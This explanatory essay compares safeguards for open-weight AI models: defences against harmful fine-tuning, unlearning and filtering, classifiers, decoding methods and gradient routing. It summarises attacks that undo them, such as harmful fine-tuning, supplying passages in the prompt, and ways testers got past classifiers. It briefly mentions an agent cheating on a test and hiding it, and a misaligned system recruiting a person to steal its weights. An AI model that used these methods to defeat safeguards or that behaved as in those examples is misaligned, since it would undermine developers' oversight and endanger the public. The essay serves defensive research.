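In 1977 Trevor Kletz, of the British chemical company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", in which he asked whether chemical plants needed such large stocks of flammable and toxic material. In *Inherently Safer Design*, a 2012 article for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), Dennis Hendershot sorts safety measures into four groups. Inherent measures change the materials or conditions to remove or reduce the hazard. Passive measures, such as a sturdier vessel, work without any device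 operating. Active measures include sprinklers and automatic controls, and procedural measures include training and safety rules. Hendershot considers inherent and passive measures the most reliable, partly because nobody can defeat an inherent measure without changing the process itself.

*Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), ranks workplace safety measures in five levels. Employers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then substitute something safer, then add engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation. Administrative controls, such as training and limits on access, come fourth, and protective equipment comes last. The top three levels rank higher because they depend less on what workers do. NIOSH notes that elimination and substitution may be simplest and cheapest while a process is being designed, and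 can be the hardest to add to an existing one. The strongest mechanisms are therefore often available only early, which may be one reason people attribute their effectiveness to timing.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) applies a shorter ranking to the most capable AI models. The ranking comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, and puts inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users third. Design comes first because a built-in property is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail or be bypassed, and users may ignore instructions. Ziosi and colleagues follow this logic by discussing data first, then the model, the system around it, and the wider world. But they doubt that developers can rank AI safeguards in advance, because filtering works well for some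 hazards and poorly for others.

The engineering ranking also rests on the assumption that nobody wants to bring the hazard back. A plant that has stopped using chlorine stays free of it unless someone buys more, and the operator has little reason to. But someone who downloads a model may have a strong reason to restore what the developer removed. The ranking was mainly a response to accidents and neglect, so it fits careless fine-tuning better than deliberate attacks.

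Some hazards can't be removed without losing the benefit. Hendershot's example is petrol, which is useful because it burns. Knowledge of pathogens helps people develop vaccines, and much of the knowledge needed to attack computers is also needed to defend them. The engineering terms can also be matched to AI methods in more than one way. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, linked inherently safe design to interpretable models that rely on real causes, not to removing knowledge.

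### Five types of safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the practices of the Forum's members, who are leading AI developers, and groups safeguards into five types. The Forum says little about open-weight models beyond noting that their developers may need different practices, so the effects of open weights in the last column below are inferred from what each type of safeguard depends on.

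| Type | Aim | Examples | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Keep the model from having dangerous knowledge or skills | Data filtering, unlearning | Comes with every copy, but users can supply the knowledge through fine-tuning or a prompt |
| Behavioural alignment | Keep the model from using them | Refusal training, reinforcement learning from human ratings | Comes with every copy, but users can train it away |
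| Detection and intervention | Notice dangerous use and respond | Classifiers, human review | Works only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it |
| Access control | Limit who can use the model and what it can reach | Identity checks, staged release, sealed-off computers | The developer can't enforce it on downloaded copies |
| Ecosystem support | Help other people defend themselves | Warning systems, screening of DNA orders | Keeps working, because it doesn't depend on control of the model |

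A developer can predict a lot from a safeguard's type if the safeguard acts outside the model's weights. For example, an identity check on a company's website doesn't restrict a copy of the model on someone else's computer. The type is less informative for safeguards inside the weights. Capability limitation includes both filtering and unlearning, but Rathi and Radford found their strongest token filtering much harder to undo than the unlearning method RMU. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that small datasets may be enough to restore "unlearned" capabilities.

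The Forum is also cautious about behavioural alignment. It says current methods change surface behaviour without altering what the model can do. For now, its members rely more on protections they apply after deployment, which they can implement and assess more reliably. Most of those protections don't help developers who publish their models' weights.

Ziosi and colleagues put ecosystem support last in their ordering, but fine-tuning a model can't weaken it. For example, a company that screens DNA orders can reject a dangerous one whichever model the customer consulted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes tools for tracing harmful models among its priorities, on the grounds that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public. But these measures don't make the model itself safer, so a developer can't count them towards a guarantee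 about the model's behaviour.

### Blocking harmful learning or making it ruin the model

Developers who plan to publish weights need finer distinctions among the methods that act inside them. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning. Developers can apply all fifteen at least partly before release, so classifying them by timing would put most in the same group.

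An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, and a defence can try to prevent either. Twelve of the fifteen defences mainly use what Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring, which aims to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three use self-destruction, which lets harmful training proceed but tries to make it ruin the model's general abilities.

The fifteen defences also share four mathematical templates. In each, the developer trains the model to minimise a loss that starts from ordinary safety training:

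L_align = L_s + L_c

L_s is the error on refusing harmful requests, and L_c is the error on ordinary tasks. L_h, used below, is the error on giving harmful answers, and the attacker wants to reduce it. As before, θ stands for the weights, and α, β and λ set the strength of the added terms.

One template tries to put the model in a "basin" where small disturbances don't affect its safety:

loss = max L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ), over all disturbances δ in a set Δ

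During training, a program searches for the disturbance that does the most damage, and the model learns to behave safely despite it. Vaccine, for example, disturbs the model's activations. The developer has to limit the size of the disturbances, so this approach assumes that an attacker will make only limited changes to the model, but fine-tuning has no such limit.

RepNoise illustrates a template that tries to remove harmful information:

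loss = L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ)

The minus sign rewards the model for being bad at harmful answers. R_purge penalises any useful structure in the model's activations on harmful prompts. RepNoise does this by pushing those activations towards random noise. The developer can remove only the structure that already exists, and the attacker's training may build more.

Look-ahead defences simulate an attack and judge the model by its condition afterwards:

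loss = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is the weights after the simulated attack

The penalty R depends on what the developer wants to happen when the model is under attack. Booster, an anchoring method, simulates one harmful update and penalises the resulting fall in L_h. CTRAP, a self-destruction method, also simulates one harmful update, but then trains the altered model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. TAR simulates an attack of several updates. A real attacker can run more updates than any of these methods simulates.

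The last template is a "coupling trap", which links harmful progress to damage elsewhere:

loss = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ)

SEAM uses a loss term, L_couple, to make the gradient for harmful answers point in the opposite direction from the gradient for ordinary tasks. An update that improves harmful answers should then make the model worse at ordinary tasks. But the developer trains this opposition into one set of weights, and nothing maintains it once an attacker starts changing them.

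Some defences fit more than one template. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote, which trains a model against automatically generated LoRA attacks, as a basin defence in their table but discuss it with the look-ahead defences in their text. Hendershot mentions a similar dispute about whether a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is an inherent or a passive measure. He thinks the label doesn't matter if the design is appropriate.

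### Six defences under longer training

The analysis suggests that these defences will weaken as an attacker keeps training. To test this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of them to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. Three were basin defences:

- **Vaccine**.
- **VAA**, which disturbs weights and gives extra attention to the safety examples the model handles worst.
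- **SAM-unlearning**, which trains an unlearning method to withstand small changes to the weights.

Booster and CTRAP represented the look-ahead template, and SDD the coupling trap. SDD teaches a model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text, in the hope that training the model to give harmful answers will also damage its ability to follow instructions. The team did not test a defence that removes harmful information.

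The team attacked each defended model by using LoRA to fine-tune it on 9,000 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Each run went through the examples three times, for a total of 3,375 updates, about three times the maximum in TamperBench. Six defences, four models and three learning rates made 72 runs. The team also attacked the undefended models the same way.

Most earlier tests reported results at a single stopping point. Here the team measured each model at 21 points during the attack. They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, using 1,000 new requests, and measured capability as average accuracy on 600 questions from four standard tests.

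Harmfulness was higher at the end of training than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. In most runs, it rose during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as in the undefended model. The defences made the least difference on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

The count of 72 out of 72 is less conclusive than it sounds, because it includes even tiny rises, and the smallest was 0.022. The comparison with undefended models and the effect on capability are more informative. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

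| Defence and model | Intended strategy | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Anchoring | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Anchoring | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Anchoring | 0.241, after a peak of 0.363 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Self-destruction | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |

VAA on Zephyr was the exception, as harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defence made the model much less capable. Before the attack, the defended model scored 0.425 on capability, compared with 0.664 for the original Zephyr. TAR had a similar problem in TamperBench. Zloczower and colleagues also can't say whether VAA would have kept protecting Zephyr if the attack had continued.

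The experiment has other limits. The team ran each combination once, although Qi and colleagues had shown that a different random seed can change the outcome, and used only one set of harmful examples. It also had to adapt SAM-unlearning, which other researchers had designed to remove biology knowledge, to preserve refusals. These limits weaken comparisons between defences more than they weaken the general finding, since the same pattern appeared on all four models.

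### Whether the hazard is gone or only hidden

The capability scores show that a developer can infer little about a defence's effect from its intended strategy. VAA is supposed to stop harmful learning, but on Qwen3 harmfulness still rose and capability fell to roughly chance level, which is closer to the aim of a self-destruction defence. CTRAP is supposed to ruin a model that someone trains for harm, but on Zephyr the attacked model became very harmful and kept most of its capability.

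The templates were not much better at predicting results. Vaccine and VAA share a template, yet Vaccine on Llama-2 gave the attacker a more harmful and more capable model than the one released. Knowing the exact method would not have been enough either, because VAA had very different results on Zephyr and Qwen3.

A mechanism label usually records what the designer intended. Zloczower and colleagues explicitly describe their strategies as intended effects. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) also sort unlearning methods by intention, and report that many methods meant to remove knowledge seem only to suppress it.

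Researchers can test what a safeguard has done by trying to bring the behaviour back with something that couldn't have taught it. *Deep Ignorance* did this by fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which undid circuit breaking but not filtering.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) takes the same approach with a network small enough to examine in detail. The network outputs which attributes an input has, and the researchers trained it to leave out one of them. They trained only the part of the network that produces the answers and left the part that processes the input unchanged. They then recovered the missing answer by changing only its bias, a constant added to the output for every input. A constant can't indicate which inputs have the attribute, so the network must still have been detecting it.

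The same study helps explain why designers often end up with suppression. The network's representations of different attributes overlapped, so a simple edit that deleted one attribute also deleted another. Developers of large models may similarly have to choose between leaving some of what they want to remove in the model and losing something useful.

An attack can succeed even when the model has no hidden knowledge. Ren and colleagues discuss attacks that search for numerical inputs that make a model give a chosen answer. These attacks can produce facts the model has never seen, because the search puts the information into the input. Long fine-tuning on biology papers is an unreliable test for a similar reason, since the papers may teach the model something new. Researchers can check for this by running the same attack on a matched model that never learned the material. If both models start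 producing the material equally fast, the attack gives little evidence about whether the safeguard left any knowledge behind.

### A broad order of failure

Supporters of classifying by mechanism can accept that the detailed labels are unreliable and still defend a simpler division into removal, suppression and external guards. When people have the model's weights, external guards should fail first, suppression next and removal last.

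The evidence for this order is fairly strong. Defeating an external guard takes no training, because a user can run the model without it. Undoing suppression takes some training, but often not much. The second update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques for making open-weight models resist misuse. The filtered biology models, by comparison, still lagged behind the unfiltered one after 10,000 updates. These gaps are large enough that a developer could misjudge the details of a method and still get the order right.

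Guide 51 ranks protections in much the same way, although it was not written for model weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise treats its levels of unlearning as a "robustness ladder". The lowest level is behavioural suppression, which holds only against people who use the model in standard ways and can't see inside it. At the next level, the knowledge inside the model is weaker, but an attacker may still recover part of it.

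But the order depends on the kind of change. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 biology questions, then tested each safeguard with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage, while models with circuit breaking often still failed, so suppression held up better than removal in this test. No safeguard or combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the passage supplied.

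This reversal is less worrying than it looks if the dangerous text is easy to find, because a person who has the right passage may not need the model to read it for them. It matters more when the model is an agent that can search for material and combine many sources.

What the developer wants to prevent matters too. Filtering out toxic text is nominally a form of removal, but it gave little extra protection against harmful fine-tuning.

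The groups also overlap in how hard they are to undo. Rathi and Radford found document filtering only somewhat harder to undo than RMU, and VAA kept harmfulness low on Zephyr for 3,375 updates without removing any knowledge from the training data. Removal is last in the order, but it is not necessarily permanent. Casper and colleagues say that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make this sufficiently difficult.

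Developers can usually recognise an external guard by looking at the system, but they need a recovery experiment to distinguish removal from suppression. The label adds almost nothing if that experiment is as long as a full attack, because a full attack already measures the safeguard's durability. A short run on harmless text takes much less compute and requires no dangerous data. If the behaviour returns, the safeguard was suppression and is unlikely to withstand a deliberate attack. Otherwise, the developer still has to run the full attack.

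## Classifying by what a method requires

A developer can often tell that a safeguard will fail after release by listing what it needs to work, without attacking it. The developer supplies some of these inputs once, while building the model, and their effect stays in the finished weights. Someone has to keep supplying the others for as long as people use the model.

| Input | When someone must supply it | Example of a safeguard that needs it |
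|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful data | Once | Data filtering |
| A set of material to forget | Once | Unlearning |
| A simulated attacker | Once | TAR |
| Computing power to train from scratch | Once | Any change to the pretraining data |
| A decoding procedure, which picks each token of a reply | Whenever the model writes | SafeBeam |
| A classifier | At every exchange | Input and output filters |
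| Control of fine-tuning | Whenever anyone fine-tunes the model | Fine-tuning-stage defences |
| A secret key or trusted hardware | Whenever the model runs | BackdoorAlign, encrypted weights |
| User identification | For as long as users have access | Different levels of access for different customers |

If a safeguard depends on a continuing input, its protection should lapse when that input stops. Publishing the weights usually stops it, because whoever runs a downloaded copy decides what to supply. A cooperative user may keep supplying the input. The Frontier Model Forum notes that classifiers and user monitoring may also suit companies that build on someone else's model, but the original developer can't guarantee that those companies will use these safeguards.

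### SafeBeam

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) describes a safeguard that works partly in pretraining and partly when the model writes a reply. In pretraining, classifiers scored web text for harmfulness. A program then inserted a special tag at random positions in only the unsafe passages, with the tags amounting to 5% of each passage's length. The model learned to predict the tag like any other token, so it should give the tag a high probability when the text so far looks harmful. The team also included a small share of tagged examples in post-training to preserve this association.

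SafeBeam, the decoding procedure, uses that probability to steer the reply:

1. The program keeps several unfinished replies at once (Sam and colleagues used ten) and extends each with several likely next tokens.
2. For every extended reply, it computes the probability that the tag would come next.
3. It discards the half of the replies with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps the replies that the model rates most probable as text, and starts again.

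In this invented example, the program has four candidates and keeps two.

| Candidate | Probability as text | Probability that the tag comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | Discarded |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | Kept |
| C | 0.20 | 0.12 | Discarded |
| D | 0.10 | 0.01 | Kept |

Ordinary beam search would have kept A and B. The program has nothing to measure in step 2 unless training included the tags. A model trained with them still assigns a probability to the tag when there is no search, but nobody uses it.

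Maini and colleagues tested models with 1.7 billion weights that had been safety-trained and then fine-tuned on harmless maths problems. Attack success is the share of harmful requests a model complied with.

| Version | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining data | 38.8% |
| Safer pretraining data, no tags | 20.0% |
| Safer pretraining data with tags, and SafeBeam | About 8% |
| Ordinary pretraining, with tags only in post-training | About 30% |

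The pretraining half matters, because adding the tags late lost most of the benefit. To test the decoding half, Sam and colleagues ran the same models with and without SafeBeam, and attacked each with strings of characters that a program had optimised to get past refusals. Models first trained on the safety material partway through pretraining were much more robust than the others under SafeBeam, but the starting time made no noticeable difference under ordinary decoding.

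Someone who downloads such a model can choose another decoding program without training anything. Many people would do so with no bad intent, because ordinary decoding takes less compute than SafeBeam, which runs the model on every candidate. The safer pretraining data would still have some effect, so 20.0% is probably a better estimate for a downloaded copy than 8%, although the 20.0% figure comes from a model without tags.

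*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes another decoding-time safeguard, which needs a second, safety-trained model. It mixes the second model's predictions into the first few tokens of each reply. Across five pairs of models, refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. But one of the protected models, Llama-3.1-8B, also refused 40.0% of harmless test prompts, up from 5.6%. Users who run their own copy would have a good reason to leave out the second model.

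### Input and output classifiers

Classifiers can protect a hosted model well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's previous system checked prompts and replies separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that the reply looked innocent when read without the prompt.

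The team replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the reply as the model writes it. It then built a two-stage version to save computing power, in which a small classifier reads everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. Because the first stage doesn't block anything itself, many false alarms are acceptable.

Paid testers tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. The team counted an attack as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

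| System | Test queries | High-risk attacks found | Attacks per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

These counts are small. At the old system's rate, testers would have found only about four attacks on the exchange classifier, so finding two could be luck. The two-stage result is stronger, since testers found five attacks and the old rate would have given about eleven. However, the team had changed the questions and the payments by then, and experts outside the programme found methods that worked against the two-stage system on most questions.

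The final version, published in January 2026, adds a linear probe. This is a simple calculation on the activations that the model produces anyway:

probability of harm = σ(W·a + b)

Here a is the activations, W and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe takes almost no computing power to run and screens all the traffic. A combination of the probe and a separate classifier then checks whatever the probe flags. The whole system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the single exchange classifier. In a trial on real traffic that didn't block any exchanges, the system flagged 0.05% of them, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the original system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the protected model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

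Someone who holds the weights can leave out all of these safeguards, as with any external guard. That includes the probe, which reads the model's internal activations but is separate from the model.

A person who holds the weights would also get a more capable model than someone who has to evade the classifiers, because disguising attacks can make the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of these attacks to Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

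### Keys and trusted hardware

A secret key can restrain a model or unlock it, which determines what happens when the key is missing. BackdoorAlign's secret string restrains the model, so leaving it out removes the protection. This fits the claim that protection lapses when an input it continually needs stops.

Protection lapses when a missing input was restraining the model, but not when the model needs that input to run. Encrypted weights are an example of the second case, because nobody can run the model without the key. A developer could store the key in a trusted chip that decrypts and runs the model without revealing the weights to the chip's owner. Some data-centre processors already offer protected computing of this general kind. If the developer withdraws the key, that copy of the model stops working, which also ends any harmful use of it.

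This kind of hardware lock removes most of what people want from open weights, since users can't inspect the model or freely fine-tune it. It controls who can run the model but not what they ask it to do. If one person extracts the decrypted weights and shares them, the developer can't restore the protection. There is also much less evidence for hardware locks as safety measures than for classifiers. Fine-tuning experiments can't provide that evidence, because the main question is whether a chip can protect secret data from its owner.

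A developer can get part of the same effect without encryption by withholding some of the weights. This works only if the dangerous knowledge is in a known part of the network, but ordinary training doesn't keep it in one place.

### Gradient routing

Gradient routing trains a model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in weights that the developer can later remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of each layer for the target subject and treated the training text in three ways.

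| Training text | What the program does | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Runs the whole network, then sets the gradients for the general weights to zero | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Switches off the reserved weights | General weights only |
| Everything else | Trains normally | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The general weights have already had practice at working without them.

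Like data filtering, this method needs labelled data only once, but mistakes in the labels do less damage. When Rathi and Radford randomly changed some of the labels their token filter used, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could partly compensate by removing any token that looked at all medical. Large enough models still learned most other subjects from the remaining text, but stricter filtering lowered performance on all subjects. The biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* involved a similar compromise. According to Shilov and colleagues, it caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

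With gradient routing, a document that the labelling missed does less harm because of an effect called absorption. Once the labelled examples have made the reserved weights good at the subject, unlabelled text on that subject also mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients.

They also measured how much knowledge escaped into the rest of the network. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They defined leakage as

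leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to do equally well ÷ Spanish tokens left unlabelled

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were left unlabelled. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage, which is the ratio of the second number to the first, was about 0.007. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02, and it was lower in larger models. Even the largest of these models was tiny, though, and Spanish is much easier to tell apart from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology.

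A second experiment tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The team then counted how many fine-tuning updates the model needed to predict biology articles as well as an ordinary model did. It needed 350 after gradient routing and 50 after RMU, the unlearning method. It needed 325 when only biology articles had been filtered out of the training data, and 350 when medicine, chemistry and earth science had been filtered out too. Gradient routing therefore matched the stricter filter while keeping more of the neighbouring subjects. But it made training less efficient, leaving the model with about as much general knowledge as an ordinary model would reach with 5% less computing power.

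In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. They trained models with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

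They scored each model by the fraction of training an ordinary model needed to predict the same text equally well. A score of 1 on a removed subject means removal achieved nothing, and lower is better. When the team labelled only half of the training data, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects and data filtering scored 0.85. A model that scores 0.60 is still far from ignorant of the subject, though part of the score reflects general language skill that no method tries to remove. With complete labels, GRAM and filtering performed about equally well, but filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM needed one.

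A GRAM model's requirements after training depend on how the developer uses it. A company that hosts the model can switch on the virology module for approved laboratories and leave it off for everyone else. That protection lasts only while the company controls the model and checks who its users are. A developer who publishes the weights can delete the module first, so that users cannot switch it back on. However, anyone who obtained a copy of the deleted module could restore the full capability at once.

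Without the module, an attacker has to teach the model the subject again. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did, but they fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used. They tested models with up to 5 billion weights and don't know whether the separation would survive post-training.

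### Differences among methods that need no continuing input

Sorting methods by what they require is less useful once a developer has ruled out methods that need ongoing input. RMU, data filtering and gradient routing all need labelled data once and nothing after release, but the Wikipedia model relearned biology seven times as fast after RMU as after gradient routing. Rathi and Radford found an even larger gap between RMU and their strongest token filter.

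A supporter of the scheme could answer that one-time inputs also differ in size. RMU works on a finished model, while filtering and gradient routing require training from scratch, so perhaps safeguards that need more compute up front last longer. That fits these comparisons, but not the results for harmful requests in *Safety Pretraining*.

Maini and colleagues used the same safety scores to build several sets of pretraining data, then trained a new model on each. After the harmless maths fine-tuning, the model trained only on the safest text complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on ordinary data. Adding rewritten versions of harmful passages that explained the dangers lowered the rate to 33.6%. Examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and lessons on why the behaviour was harmful lowered it to 20.0%. All these models needed labelled data and training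 from scratch, and none needed anything from the developer after release, so the differences came from what the team did with the harmful text.

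## Classifying by threat model

Two safeguards with the same requirements can fail against different people, so researchers also sort safeguards by threat. A threat model describes who or what might cause harm, what access they have to the model, and how much money, computing time, data or skill they have. For example, a clinic that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own notes has the same access as a criminal who fine-tunes it on papers about viruses, but only the criminal is trying to defeat a safeguard.

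An attacker can mount a serious attack on a small budget. The fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues' study of filtered biology data, took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. A threat model that allows an attacker a weekend and two rented chips therefore includes these attacks.

### Four sources of harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the risks of very capable AI by what drives the harm. The last column below is an inference from the paper's definitions.

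| Source | What goes wrong | Example | What could undo a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person deliberately uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | Someone uses a coding agent to break into a company | Tampering by that person |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly does something its developer did not intend | An agent cheats on a test and hides it | The developer's own later training |
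| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing it | An agent overloads a power line that it doesn't know needs repair | Careless changes to the model or its surroundings |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and systems interact badly, and no single one is at fault | Companies cut safety testing because their rivals do | Pressures that no safeguard on a single model can remove |

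The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. For misuse, it mainly recommends keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them, by securing the weights, restricting access and monitoring use. For misalignment, it recommends training the model to behave as intended and limiting the damage if that training fails. Most of the advice on misuse assumes that the developer controls the weights, so it doesn't apply to developers who publish them.

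The four categories can overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that gets a malicious person to help it steal its own weights.

Researchers who study tampering more often sort threats by the attacker's level of access, from writing prompts to holding the weights. Casper and colleagues also describe a supply-chain threat. Open-weight models often move between many parties in several countries, any of whom can plant harmful behaviour before passing the model on. The person who finally runs the model may then be the victim. An output classifier could help this user, who has good reason to keep the classifier running.

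### One set of models, several attacks

O'Brien and colleagues ran many kinds of attack on the same models, so their results show how the ranking of two safeguards changes with the threat. The table compares filtering with circuit breaking, which the team combined with latent adversarial training in some tests.

| What the attacker does | Which safeguard did better |
|---|---|
| Puts 16 example questions and answers in the prompt | Circuit breaking |
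| Adds text that a program has optimised to get correct answers | Filtering, on average |
| Disturbs the model's activations | Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training on multiple-choice questions; filtering when the options weren't shown together |
| Fine-tunes on harmless text | Filtering |
| Fine-tunes on biology papers | Filtering |
| Supplies a passage containing the answer | Circuit breaking |
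| Fine-tunes the model and supplies the passage | Neither withstood the attack, even in combination |

The test with a passage, which the team calls "open book", has 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The team wanted questions that an expert could answer without help and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

Filtering the training data kept the models from learning the facts, but they could still use information in the prompt, so only circuit breaking helped much when the prompt contained the answer.

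The combined safeguards probably failed in the last test because fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, and the passage then supplied the facts that filtering had removed. Each safeguard covered the other's weakness only if the attacker used one method at a time, but someone who has the weights can use both.

These results complicate any ranking of threats by access. Someone who can only write prompts has the least access. Yet filtered models answered well when a prompt included the right passage, but still did worse than the unfiltered model after thousands of training updates on biology papers. However, the prompt writer had to find the passage first, and each passage helped with only one narrow question.

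The same weakness could be useful in a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. The model could then help a vaccine laboratory without storing the knowledge in its weights. This works only if the company controls the database and the information is hard to find elsewhere.

### O'Brien's reassessment

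The paper had played down the danger of supplying text in the prompt, on the grounds that people who can find the text can read it themselves.

In autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien, one of the paper's two lead authors, withdrew much of that reassurance. He now says that filtering alone isn't enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them on the filtered-out material or put it in the prompt. He has not disowned the measurements, but he thinks the paper presented filtering too favourably and should have stressed how it fails.

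O'Brien says the argument that AI gives only limited help comes from the chatbots of summer 2025. A chatbot may save a reader an hour by explaining a paper, but an agent can work through many papers, write programs and correct its own errors. He cites his own work, in which a group of Claude agents runs his experiments around the clock and helps him enormously, even though he knows how to code.

His example comes from programming, which developers train models on heavily. An agent that had to look up every basic fact about viruses would probably be a much worse assistant. The open-book test doesn't measure how much worse, because its questions were about single facts that a short abstract already contained. But O'Brien's experience is a good reason to doubt the old assumption that people who can find information gain little from a model that can use it.

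He thinks a lasting safeguard would have to stop a model both from learning about a dangerous subject and from reasoning about it when someone supplies the text. In his view, scaling up known techniques won't achieve that, though aggressive filtering may help for a while. Casper and colleagues raise the related question of whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless text that a filter has let through. Models can sometimes infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of information, and better reasoning should make that easier.

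Between the paper and the reassessment, O'Brien changed his view of what an attacker could do with a model that can read, while the filtered models stayed the same.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried removing data from a much larger model in 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of the company's open-weight Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas.

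As this post-training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general midtraining data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both for the open-weight version and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which an agent tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts at each task. The company also tested a version of the model trained without the removals. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

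| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the earlier model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they took away only about a sixth of the model's improvement over K3, which was 57.2 percentage points without the removals, so the released model is still strong at hacking. Casper and colleagues had listed as an open question whether filtering can limit skills as closely connected as attacking and defending computers. Moonshot's result suggests that a model can learn much of what it needs for both from general coding practice, although the filtering may also have missed some security material.

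Whether the safeguard succeeded depends on the threat model. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This aim concerns what the release adds to existing tools. Maier reports that, by Moonshot's account, K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

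The comparison with closed models doesn't account for access, since a criminal might get more help from a downloaded model that solves 81% of the tasks than from a better model behind a hosting company's safeguards. The DeepSeek result supports Moonshot's case better, because it suggests that attackers could already download a model that did slightly better on the same test. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, who can use them to inspect old software that gets little attention.

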